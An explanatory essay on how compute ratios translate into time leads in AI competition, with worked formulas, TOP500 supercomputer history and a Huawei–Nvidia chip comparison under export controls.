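# How unequal or slowing compute growth changes the time lead that a compute ratio is worth

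## How a compute ratio becomes a number of months

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI systems, and it comes from specialized chips in data centers. Training with more compute has generally produced more capable models, and having more compute also lets a company run more copies of a finished model at once. To judge how far one company or country is ahead of another in AI, people therefore often start by comparing their compute, usually as a ratio. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the US policy research institute RAND, puts American compute capacity at roughly ten times China's.

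Most arguments about AI competition, though, are about how soon the rival will have what the leader has now. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* converts the same tenfold American advantage into a lead of about one to two years. This conversion depends on how fast compute grows. A tenfold advantage equals a one-year lead if compute grows tenfold a year, and a two-year lead if it grows about 3.2 times a year. In an industry that grew by 5 percent a year, the same ratio would be worth about 47 years.

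### What the ratio counts

The compute used for a single job, such as training one model, is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The capacity of a fleet of chips is more often measured relative to a reference chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. B300-equivalents work the same way, with a newer Nvidia chip as the reference.

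The growth rate depends on the unit used to measure compute. Besides raw compute, chips differ in memory and in how fast they pass data to one another, and both matter a good deal for running a trained model. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

A side's compute stock is all the working chips it can use, and its purchases are the chips it adds in a year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire measures a chipmaker's yearly output as the performance of each chip times the number produced, and the same multiplication converts a year's purchases into compute. Purchased chips are not usable until they are installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but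 that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, assuming installation takes one or two quarters.

Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model. It can grow faster or slower than the stock, for reasons explained below. All these quantities count only hardware. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let the same compute produce a more capable model. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from those methods.

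The compute ratio, R, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's on the same date, with the same measure for both. The choice of whose compute to compare also matters. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* addresses the objection that a United States with five times China's compute should be more than three to six months ahead. It replies that many companies and uses share each country's chips. Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the project's scenario, China has 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and puts 10 of those percentage points into a single national effort. Google's whole fleet would have 1.5 times as much compute as that effort, a ratio worth about three months if compute grows 4.5 times a year. At the same growth rate, the national ratio of five would be worth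 thirteen months.

### Current lag and catch-up time

"Fourteen months ahead" can mean that the leader had the follower's current compute fourteen months ago, which is the current lag, or that the follower will take fourteen months to reach the leader's current compute, which is the catch-up time. The difference often matters, but when it doesn't, "time lead" refers to either.

Take a leader with 5 units of compute and a follower with 1, so that R = 5, and suppose the two sides pass each level on these dates:

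| Level of compute | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 14 months ago | today | 14 |
| 5 units | today | in 28 months | 28 |

The current lag is 14 months and the catch-up time is 28 months. The leader has 5 units today, and the follower will reach 5 units in 28 months, so the lag measured on that day will be 28 months. Today's catch-up time is therefore the same as the lag on the day the follower reaches 5 units, because both measure the time between the leader reaching that level and the follower reaching it. This holds without any assumption about growth.

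Anyone with good records of the leader's past compute can look up the current lag, but an estimate of the catch-up time is only as accurate as the forecast of the follower's growth.

The economist Sicherl (1987) drew this distinction for wages and living standards in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, under the names ex-post and ex-ante time distance. Sicherl added that policy can influence only the ex-ante distance, because the follower's growth has yet to happen. The same applies to export controls, the US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips, memory and chipmaking equipment to China. New controls can lengthen China's catch-up time from the day they take effect, but they cannot change the lag that already exists on that day.

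### The basic rule

Suppose the leader's compute multiplies by the same factor G every year. After T years it has grown by G multiplied by itself T times, or G^T. The current lag is the stretch of time over which the leader grew from the follower's present level to its own present level, which is to say by a factor of R. So G^T = R. Taking logarithms gives T = ln R / ln G in years, or

**lag in months = 12 × ln R / ln G**

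The catch-up time has the same formula, with the follower's growth factor in place of the leader's, because the follower has to grow by a factor of R to reach the leader's current compute. When both sides grow by the same steady factor, the two times are equal, and both the ratio and the lead in months stay constant. People who quote a ratio as a single number of months are assuming this case.

A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so a tenfold compute ratio is worth a lead of about 3.3 doubling times, however long a doubling takes.

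| Yearly growth factor | Months for R = 2 (one doubling) | Months for R = 5 | Months for R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5x | 5.5 | 13 | 18 |
| 3x | 7.6 | 18 | 25 |
| 2x | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| 1.4x | 25 | 57 | 82 |

A tenfold ratio is worth a year and a half in the top row and almost seven years in the bottom one. An error in the ratio changes the lead fairly little, because the lead is proportional to the ratio's logarithm. At 4.5x annual growth, a ratio of 8 gives 17 months and a ratio of 12 gives 20. An error in the growth rate can change the lead much more, especially when growth is slow. For a tenfold ratio, lowering growth from 4.5x to 4x adds less than two months, but lowering it from 1.4x to 1.2x adds nearly six years.

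Sicherl's figures for Yugoslavia in 1971 show that a larger ratio can mean a shorter time lag when growth is faster. The richer regions had 2.44 times as many cars per head as the poorer ones, the largest ratio among the twelve indicators compared. But car ownership there was growing by almost 22 percent a year, so the lag was 4.1 years, the shortest of the twelve. The ratio for employment relative to the labor force was only 1.35, but that indicator was growing by 1.7 percent a year, which made the lag 17.6 years.

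Sicherl also states that if both sides drop to the same lower growth rate, the ratio between them stays the same but the time distance lengthens. In the table, a tenfold ratio goes from 25 months to 40 when growth falls from 3x to 2x, because the follower needs longer to grow tenfold. The full change takes time to appear in the measured lag.

### When the two sides grow at different rates

The general rule needs a few lines of calculus. Write L(t) for the leader's compute at date t, F(t) for the follower's, and B for the current lag in years. By definition, the leader had the follower's present compute B years ago:

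L(t − B) = F(t)

This has to stay true as time passes, so both sides of the equation must change at the same rate. Differentiate with respect to t, and remember that B may itself be changing:

L′(t − B) × (1 − dB/dt) = F′(t)

Here L′ and F′ are the amounts of compute that each side adds per year. Next, divide the left side by L(t − B) and the right side by F(t). The first equation makes these the same number, so the step is legitimate. An amount added per year, divided by the level, is a growth rate g (for steady growth, the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so 4x a year is a g of 1.39). Rearranging gives

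**dB/dt = 1 − gF(now) / gL(then)**

where "then" is the date on which the leader stood at the follower's present level.

Whether the follower's lag grows or shrinks depends on how fast its compute is growing now compared with how fast the leader's compute grew when it was at the same level. The leader's current growth does not affect this comparison. If the follower matches the leader's earlier pace, the lag stays constant, even if the compute ratio is changing. If the follower stops growing, the lag increases by a year every year.

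The dates in the earlier example are for a leader whose compute grows 4x a year and a follower whose compute grows 2x. With R = 5, the current lag is 12 × ln 5 / ln 4, or 14 months. The catch-up time is 12 × ln 5 / ln 2, or 28 months, which is double the lag because the follower's logarithmic growth rate (ln 2 = 0.69) is half the leader's (ln 4 = 1.39). The lag lengthens by 1 − 0.69/1.39 = 0.5 years per year, or six months a year.

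| Date | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Ratio | Current lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months ago | 1 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 7 | 14 |
| Today | 5 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 28 |
| In 12 months | 20 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| In 28 months | 125 | 5 | 25 | 28 | 56 |

In this example, the leader's compute quadruples each year while the follower's doubles, so the ratio between them also doubles each year and equals 5 on only one date. On that date, the leader is 14 months past the point when it had the follower's current compute, but the follower will need 28 months to reach the leader's current compute. Putting the leader's 4x growth into the basic rule gives the 14-month figure, so presenting that result as the time the follower needs understates it by a factor of two.

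By the same arithmetic, a lead shrinks when the follower grows faster. In *The Perception of Technological Gap and Technological Lag*, Koenig imagines a Country A whose technology doubles in capability every five years and a Country B whose technology doubles every three and a third. B's growth rate is one and a half times A's, so the lag should shrink by half a year per year, and in Koenig's table it falls from 20 years in 1970 to 15 in 1980, 10 in 1990 and zero in 2010. Yet the difference in units of capability grows for most of that time, from 15 units in 1970 to 192 in 1990 and 512 in 2000. Koenig calls the difference in units the "gap" and the difference in years the "lag". Whether B seems to be catching up can depend on which of the two is measured.

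Koenig's example also shows that a follower can reach the leader's present level years before it reaches parity. In 1990 Country A has 256 units and Country B has 64. B gets to 256 in under seven years, but A is well past that by then, and B doesn't reach parity until 2010. Sicherl gives the time to parity as ln R divided by the follower's growth rate minus the leader's, which yields a date only if the follower grows faster. The 2x follower in the example above will have the leader's present compute in 28 months but will never reach parity.

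Two American companies may now be in the positions of Country A and Country B. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025, a ratio of about 1.5. Epoch AI's listing *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. If compute grew at the same rate as spending from the end of 2025, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI after about 16 months, in the spring of 2027. This assumption is loose because a dollar may not buy the same amount of compute at both companies. The uncertainty ranges around the two starting figures also overlap, so the date is little more than an illustration.

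The general rule works even when growth is unsteady. Sicherl's data on real hourly earnings in Finnish manufacturing are a good test. Men earned 1.37 times as much as women in 1976 and 1.31 times as much in 1981, so women were catching up by that measure. But women's 1976 wage was about what men had earned in 1969, and their 1981 wage was what men had earned in 1970, so their lag grew from 7 years to 11.

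Wages had nearly stopped growing, and the rule accounts for the result almost exactly. Women's wages rose by about 1 percent a year between 1976 and 1981, while men's wages had been rising by more than 7 percent a year when they were at the same level, around 1969 and 1970. The lag should therefore have lengthened by about 0.87 years per year, or 4.4 years over the five, and interpolating between the yearly figures in Sicherl's table gives the same number. The ratio fell because men's wages were flat between 1976 and 1981, but this had no effect on the lag.

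### How fast compute has grown

Applying either rule to AI requires growth factors, and most of those in use come from Epoch AI. In 2024 it found that the training compute of notable models (those that are highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used) grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024. For frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when released, growth was 5.3x a year over the whole period, but 4.2x a year after a break around 2018 (90 percent interval 3.6x to 4.9x). Training compute for the largest language models had grown about 5x a year since mid-2020 (interval 3.1x to 7.3x). Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of these results.

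The post-2018 frontier figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their training compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the recent trend to 3.3x a year and makes a tenfold ratio worth 23 months instead of 19. As a rough check, Epoch AI projected growth from GPT-3, the OpenAI model of May 2020 that took about 3×10^23 FLOP, to GPT-4's release in March 2023. At 4x a year, the largest model would have used 1×10^25 FLOP by then, and at 5x, 3×10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 itself is 2×10^25.

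The latest revision is at the top of the older range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x a year. At 5x a year, a tenfold ratio in training compute is worth 17 months, with a range of 15 to 20 months across the interval.

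That rate describes the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was gaining more from post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason, than from a larger initial run. OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing throughout. Companies also now disclose less, and Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the recent part of the 5x trend rests on less data than the earlier part.

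The stock of chips has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, and that it roughly tripled in 2025. The compute in chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, during the first rush for H100s. There are signs that this growth has slowed further since, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Because the stock is the sum of past purchases, its growth will gradually fall toward 2.5x a year if purchases keep growing at that rate.

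Training runs can grow 4x or 5x a year on a stock that grows 3x partly because they have been getting longer. Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into more chips per run (1.69x a year), longer runs (1.53x) and faster chips (1.41x). Only more chips and faster chips require new hardware, and together they account for growth of about 2.4x a year, which is less than the growth of the stock. Longer runs use the same chips for more weeks. But Epoch AI expects that runs of more than about nine months will not make economic sense, and that frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years.

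The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. Each company can also change how much of its compute goes to its largest training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Such a company could double its largest run without buying more chips by cutting back on experiments, or it could shrink the run while its stock of chips grew.

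Developers cannot increase their share of world compute indefinitely, however. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which two leading developers together hold 20 percent of world compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. From about that point, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

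The growth factor in the conversion must therefore describe the same quantity as the ratio. RAND's tenfold figure is a ratio of national capacity, which is a stock. The world's stock grows 3x a year, and at that rate the ratio is worth about 25 months, slightly more than the top of Astral Codex Ten's range. Using the 5x annual growth of training runs would give 17 months. The 25 months is a current lag, and it assumes that American capacity has grown about as fast as the world's. It equals China's catch-up time only if China's own stock grows 3x a year from here.

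## Supercomputer rankings: the same ratio took more years to cross after growth slowed

By the basic rule, a given compute ratio takes longer to cross if growth slows for everyone. Growth in AI compute has not slowed for long enough to test this, but growth in supercomputer speed has. The TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, has come out twice a year since 1993. A speed that set the record in the 1990s became the minimum for making the list about eight years later. The most recent record speed to become the minimum took fifteen years.

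### How the list works

The TOP500 started as an exercise for a small conference in Germany in June 1993. Its compilers repeated it that November out of curiosity and then decided to continue, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). They rank supercomputers by Linpack, a benchmark that times a computer solving a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers and gives a score in arithmetic operations per second. A gigaflop/s is a billion operations per second, and the teraflop/s, petaflop/s and exaflop/s are each a thousand times the unit before.

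Critics object that Linpack doesn't resemble real supercomputer work. Berkeley Lab, where some of the list's editors have worked, acknowledges this criticism but points out that every machine has run the same benchmark, so scores can be compared across decades. Measuring time lags requires scores that are comparable in this way.

First place goes to the fastest machine submitted. In November 2026 that was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflop/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The 500th machine's speed is called the entry level, because a new machine has to beat it to get onto the list. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives the entry level on the same list as 2.857 petaflop/s, so the first machine was about 770 times as fast as the 500th.

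The entry level rises mainly because new machines push older ones off the bottom. ASCI Red, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories, held first place from June 1997 to June 2000. It was still among the 500 fastest when the US government retired it in 2006, according to *World's first teraflop supercomputer decommissioned* (2006). Upgrades helped it stay on the list. Its score rose from 1,068 gigaflop/s in June 1997 to 1,338 a year later, according to the copy of the June 1998 list in Parallel.ru's *Top500* (1998).

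### From record speed to entry level

If first place is the leader and 500th place is the follower, the catch-up time is the number of years from when a speed is first recorded in first place until the 500th-place system matches it.

| First place | Speed | Ratio to 500th place on that date | First list with the entry level at that speed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5, June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 140 | June 2001 | 8 |
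| ASCI Red, June 1997 | 1 teraflop/s | about 170 | June 2005 | 8 |
| Roadrunner, June 2008 | 1 petaflop/s | about 110 | June 2019 | 11 |
| Tianhe-1A, November 2010 | 2.57 petaflop/s | about 80 | November 2025 | 15 |

The crossings in the lower two rows took three and seven years longer than those in the upper two, even though their starting ratios were smaller, which should have made them shorter.

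Some of these figures come directly from the lists. TOP500's history of its first 25 years gives 59.7 gigaflop/s for the fastest machine on the 1993 list and 425 megaflop/s for the slowest. TOP500 (2019) says the June 2019 list was the first on which every machine exceeded a petaflop/s, with an entry level (the slowest machine's performance) of 1.021 petaflop/s. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) gives the November 2025 entry level as 2.57 petaflop/s.

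The ratios marked "about" depend on estimates of the entry level. The entry level was 43.8 gigaflop/s in June 2000, and projecting backward at that period's growth rate of 90 percent a year gives 6.4 gigaflop/s for June 1997. CDRinfo's *Top Two Slots on Newest TOP500 List of Supercomputers Unchanged* gives 12.64 teraflop/s for November 2008, from which the same method gives about 9 teraflop/s for June 2008. The date of June 2005 is interpolated between entry levels of 403 gigaflop/s in late 2003 and 12.64 teraflop/s in late 2008. These estimates don't need to be exact, because a 20 percent error in a ratio changes the time that the basic rule gives for it by only three to five months.

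Each row's crossing time is also the current lag on the day the crossing ended, so the last column shows how the lag changed. First place and the 500th place each took four years to go from the CM-5's speed to a teraflop/s, so the lag stayed at eight years. Going from a teraflop/s to a petaflop/s took first place 11 years and the 500th place 14, which added three years to the lag. Going from 1 to 2.57 petaflop/s took first place less than two and a half years and the 500th place almost six and a half, which added four more years.

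### Two slowdowns

In the first slowdown, growth at the list's entry level fell from 90 percent a year between 1994 and 2008 to 55 percent a year afterward, according to the November 2014 edition of TOP500's *Highlights* (2014). The list's combined performance did not show the slowdown until about five years later. TOP500 (2014) explains that a series of very large new machines, the last in June 2013, had made up for slower growth at the bottom. Once those stopped arriving, growth in the total fell too, from 93 percent in the year to June 2009 to 24 percent in the year to November 2014.

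One cause was the end of Dennard scaling, which The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* gives as the reason for the tail-off after 2008. For decades, each time chipmakers shrank a transistor, its power use fell in proportion, so they could raise a chip's clock speed without overheating it. When that stopped in the mid-2000s, most further gains had to come from adding processor cores to each machine, which costs more money and uses more electricity.

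Owners also began to replace their machines less often. The machine in 500th place in June 2009 would have ranked 274th on the previous list, so new and upgraded machines had displaced nearly half the list in six months. HPCwire (2009) called that turnover about average historically. By November 2014 the machine in 500th place would have ranked 422nd on the previous list, the lowest turnover in two decades. The two causes are hard to separate, since an owner has less reason to buy a new machine when it is only a little faster than the old one. According to The Next Platform, some buyers may also have been holding on to their budgets until exascale machines, those capable of an exaflop/s, became available.

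The second slowdown was bigger. The entry level kept growing by about 51 percent a year from November 2014 to June 2019, close to the paper's figure, but by only 15 percent a year from then until November 2026. TOP500 (2020) described a "flattening performance growth curve" after the entry level rose only from 1.23 to 1.32 petaflop/s in six months. The November 2026 list had 27 new machines, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever by a wide margin.

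This time the money seems to have gone to "AI factories", the large data centers that companies build to train and run AI models. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites the organizers' view that growth has shifted to these data centers. Few of them appear on the list, so it probably shows a slowdown in traditional supercomputing since 2019 but is poor evidence about computing as a whole.

### How well the basic rule predicts the crossings

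For a ratio of 100, the basic rule gives these catch-up times:

| Period | Yearly growth of the entry level | Years to cross a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2008 | 90 percent | 7.2 |
| 2008 to 2014 | 55 percent | 10.5 |
| June 2019 to November 2026 | 15 percent | 33 |

The CM-5 is the clearest test because both of its starting figures are in the lists. With a ratio of 140 and growth of 90 percent a year, the rule predicts 7.7 years. The entry level rose from 55.1 gigaflop/s in November 2000 to 67.8 in June 2001, so it passed the CM-5's 59.7 around January 2001, after 7.6 years. ASCI Red also fits its predicted time of about eight years, but it is weaker evidence because its starting ratio came from the same growth rate.

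For Roadrunner, the first machine on the list to pass a petaflop/s, the rule gives 10.7 years at 55 percent growth, and the crossing took 11. But a forecaster in June 2008 would not have known that growth would slow. Using the 90 percent growth rate of the previous fourteen years, they would have predicted a crossing after 7.3 years, in late 2015, which was more than three years too early.

The 55 percent figure was published in November 2014, so it can be tested as a forecast of growth after that date. The entry level was then 153.4 teraflop/s and had to grow by a factor of 6.5 to reach a petaflop/s. At 55 percent a year that takes 4.3 years, which points to early 2019. The next list after that, in June 2019, was the first with an entry level above a petaflop/s.

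Assuming the same 55 percent annual growth gives badly wrong estimates for the following years. At that rate, the list's entry level would have reached the speed of Tianhe-1A, the Chinese machine that led the list in November 2010, in about ten years, but it took fifteen. In June 2019 the entry level was only a factor of 2.5 short of that speed, or about two years' growth at the old pace, but closing the gap took more than six years.

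Tianhe-2, another Chinese machine, shows how far off such a forecast can be. It set a record of 33.86 petaflop/s in June 2013, as insideHPC's *Top500 Ranks China's Milkyway 2 Fastest Supercomputer Again* (2014) reports. The June 2014 edition of TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) gives the November 2013 entry level as 117.8 teraflop/s, and working back from that gives a starting ratio of about 350. At 55 percent a year, the entry level would have reached Tianhe-2's speed in the autumn of 2026, but it has reached only about a twelfth of that speed.

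In June 1993 the CM-5 was 140 times as fast as the machine in 500th place, the entry level for the list. In June 2019 the American machine Summit was 146 times as fast as the entry level, with 148.8 petaflop/s against 1.021. The entry level grew 130-fold in the seven years and five months after June 1993, which brought it close to the CM-5's speed. It grew only 2.8-fold in the same length of time after June 2019, so Summit's speed was still 52 times the entry level in November 2026. If growth stays at 15 percent a year, the entry level will not match Summit's speed until about 2055.

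Growth in first place's speed has slowed much less. It averaged about 44 percent a year between June 2019 and November 2026, which is why the ratio of first place to 500th rose from 146 to 770. Growth in recent years has therefore been unequal as well as slow. This doesn't change how long 500th place takes to reach Summit's speed, but at these rates 500th place will never catch up with first place.

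### How far the case carries over

The TOP500 is a good test of the arithmetic because nobody was trying to make the prediction fail. The 500th-place machine is a different one on almost every list, and its speed depends on what hundreds of separate owners buy. The list therefore provides little evidence about how a determined follower would respond to falling behind. A company trying to catch a rival can borrow money, buy more chips or cut other projects.

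The top score also rises in jumps. Tianhe-2 kept the same score from June 2013 to November 2014 while the entry level rose, so the ratio fell from about 350 to 220. LineShine entered the list in first place in June 2026. A crossing time therefore depends somewhat on which record it starts from, although the effect is reduced because the time depends on the logarithm of the ratio. At 55 percent growth, the difference between ratios of 350 and 220 is worth about a year.

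Missing machines are a bigger problem, because owners choose whether to submit. China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycott the list, according to The Next Platform (2025). China had 227 systems on the list in November 2019 and 18 in November 2026. Most of the 227 belonged to internet and cloud companies, according to HPCwire (2019). If Chinese owners kept buying machines but stopped submitting them, older and slower machines elsewhere would have stayed on the list for longer, and the entry level would have risen more slowly than the speed of the real 500th-fastest computer.

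AI systems missing from the list have the same effect. The June 2026 top ten included only one machine from a large cloud company, Microsoft's Eagle, which runs on Nvidia H100s. Yet the five largest American cloud companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that 翁 cites.

Both problems mostly concern the years after 2019. The first slowdown began in 2008, when China's presence on the list was still growing and today's kind of AI data center did not exist, so missing machines probably don't explain it. The lengthening from 8 years to 11 is therefore solid evidence, but the 15 years for Tianhe-1A and the projection to 2055 may depend heavily on which machines their owners submit.

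Linpack scores also don't reliably indicate how fast a machine is for AI. AI chips mostly compute with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than Linpack requires, and machines differ in how much speed they gain from the lower precision. LineShine is about 21 percent faster than the American machine El Capitan on Linpack, but on a related benchmark that allows lower precision, El Capitan is more than twice as fast, with 16.7 exaflop/s to LineShine's 7.9. The entry level's growth rates therefore apply only to ratios measured with Linpack.

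## Huawei and Nvidia: a growing ratio with a steady lag in chip performance

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, works under export controls that the United States and its allies wrote to slow Chinese chipmaking, while its American rival Nvidia has been speeding up. In September 2026 Epoch AI forecast that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, even though it expected the ratio of Nvidia's chip performance to Huawei's to rise from 6.75 in 2026 to about 17.5 in 2027. The lag can hold steady while the ratio grows if Nvidia's chips now improve faster than they did four years ago.

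### What the controls limit

The controls limit both how well Huawei's chips perform and how many it can make. They reduce performance mainly by keeping advanced lithography machines out of China. These machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, and the Dutch firm ASML makes almost all of them, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. SMIC, the contract manufacturer that makes most of Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC gets 224 million with the process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

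SMIC also wastes more silicon than TSMC. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips work, against 90 percent at TSMC on a comparable process. Defects spoil large dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) more often than small ones, which is probably why Huawei made its dies smaller. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters, while the older Ascend 910C has two of about 665. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, through an intermediary that got around the controls. McGuire noticed in Huawei's roadmap that the newer chip is weaker than the 910C, and suggested that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced chips inside China.

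The number of chips Huawei can make depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the computing dies and feed them data. The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese producers, chiefly CXMT, which has only begun to make HBM in volume.

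### Output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia's production will rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. It bases the Huawei figure on the memory available for each chip.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
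| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same computing dies. Huawei designed the PR version for prefill, the stage where a model processes a prompt before answering. Prefill takes a lot of computation but relatively little memory traffic, so slow memory slows it less. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors.

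With 8-bit numbers, an Ascend 950 performs about 1 petaflop/s, half as much as Nvidia's H100. A 910C equals about three quarters of an H100. At those rates, the chips in the table add up to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips add up to 23 million H100-equivalents, an average of almost four each. Nvidia therefore produces about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, although it makes only four times as many chips. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei produces no more than 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

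These are paper specifications, and Huawei probably gets less out of its chips because its software is less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei is strongest in networking. It plans systems of 8,192 tightly linked chips, while Nvidia's current racks link 72. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！* (李, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that its network raises the share of peak performance that a 100,000-chip cluster achieves from 20 to 35 percent. That would be like having 1.75 times as many chips, but Epoch AI points out that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well chips communicate in such large systems.

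### Why the lag can hold while the ratio grows

Under the basic rule, the performance ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is the factor by which Nvidia's chips have improved over Huawei's lag. If the lag stays at four years, the ratio grows whenever Nvidia's chips improve faster than before.

A ratio of 6.75 over four years means that Nvidia's chips improved by 1.6x a year, and a ratio of 17.5 means 2.0x a year. With a three-year lag, the two rates would be 1.9x and 2.6x. Huawei can keep its lag steady by matching Nvidia's earlier, slower pace until it reaches the performance levels that Nvidia passed at the faster pace.

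These growth rates are only illustrative, because Epoch AI measures the lag and the ratio in different number formats. The four-year lag comes from an 8-bit comparison with the H100, which began shipping in 2022. The ratio of 6.75 compares 4-bit performance, which is 13.5 petaflop/s for Nvidia's B300 and 2 for the Ascend 950. The ratio would be lower in 8-bit, because the B300 gains more speed than the Ascend 950 from switching to 4-bit. Blablová and Rahman list the B300 at 2.5 petaflop/s in 16-bit, which suggests about 5 in 8-bit. The Ascend 950 reaches 1 in 8-bit, so the ratio would be about 5 and Nvidia's implied growth 1.5x a year. There is no matching 4-bit lag for 2026, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode.

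Four years is also a low estimate of Huawei's lag. The Ascend 950 has half the H100's performance, so Nvidia must have passed that level between the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, which makes the lag four to six years.

The lag has not been steady so far, either. The 910C of 2024 also falls between the A100 and the H100 in 16-bit performance, with about 750 teraflop/s compared with their 312 and 989. If we count from the H100, as Epoch AI does, Huawei was two years behind in 2024 and is four years behind in 2026, because its best chip did not improve in that time.

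Whether the lag holds steady therefore depends on Huawei's roadmap. In the version Epoch AI analyzed, performance doubles in each of the next two generations. That would bring the Ascend 970 close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 came out. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the fourfold gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A single defect then ruins more silicon. If SMIC and Huawei's packaging partners can't keep their yields up, the lag will probably keep growing.

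### From scarce memory to weaker chips

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It splits Nvidia's advantage into differences in how much usable HBM each company gets and how much compute each pairs with a gigabyte of HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73x | 11x |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7x | 9x |
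| Total compute (the product) | about 200x | about 100x |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's monthly HBM production will rise from 30,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and it expects a higher share of the memory to work. Over the same period, Nvidia moves most of its production to a stronger chip, Rubin Ultra, so each gigabyte Huawei gains matters less. By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips hold it back nearly as much as its shortage of memory.

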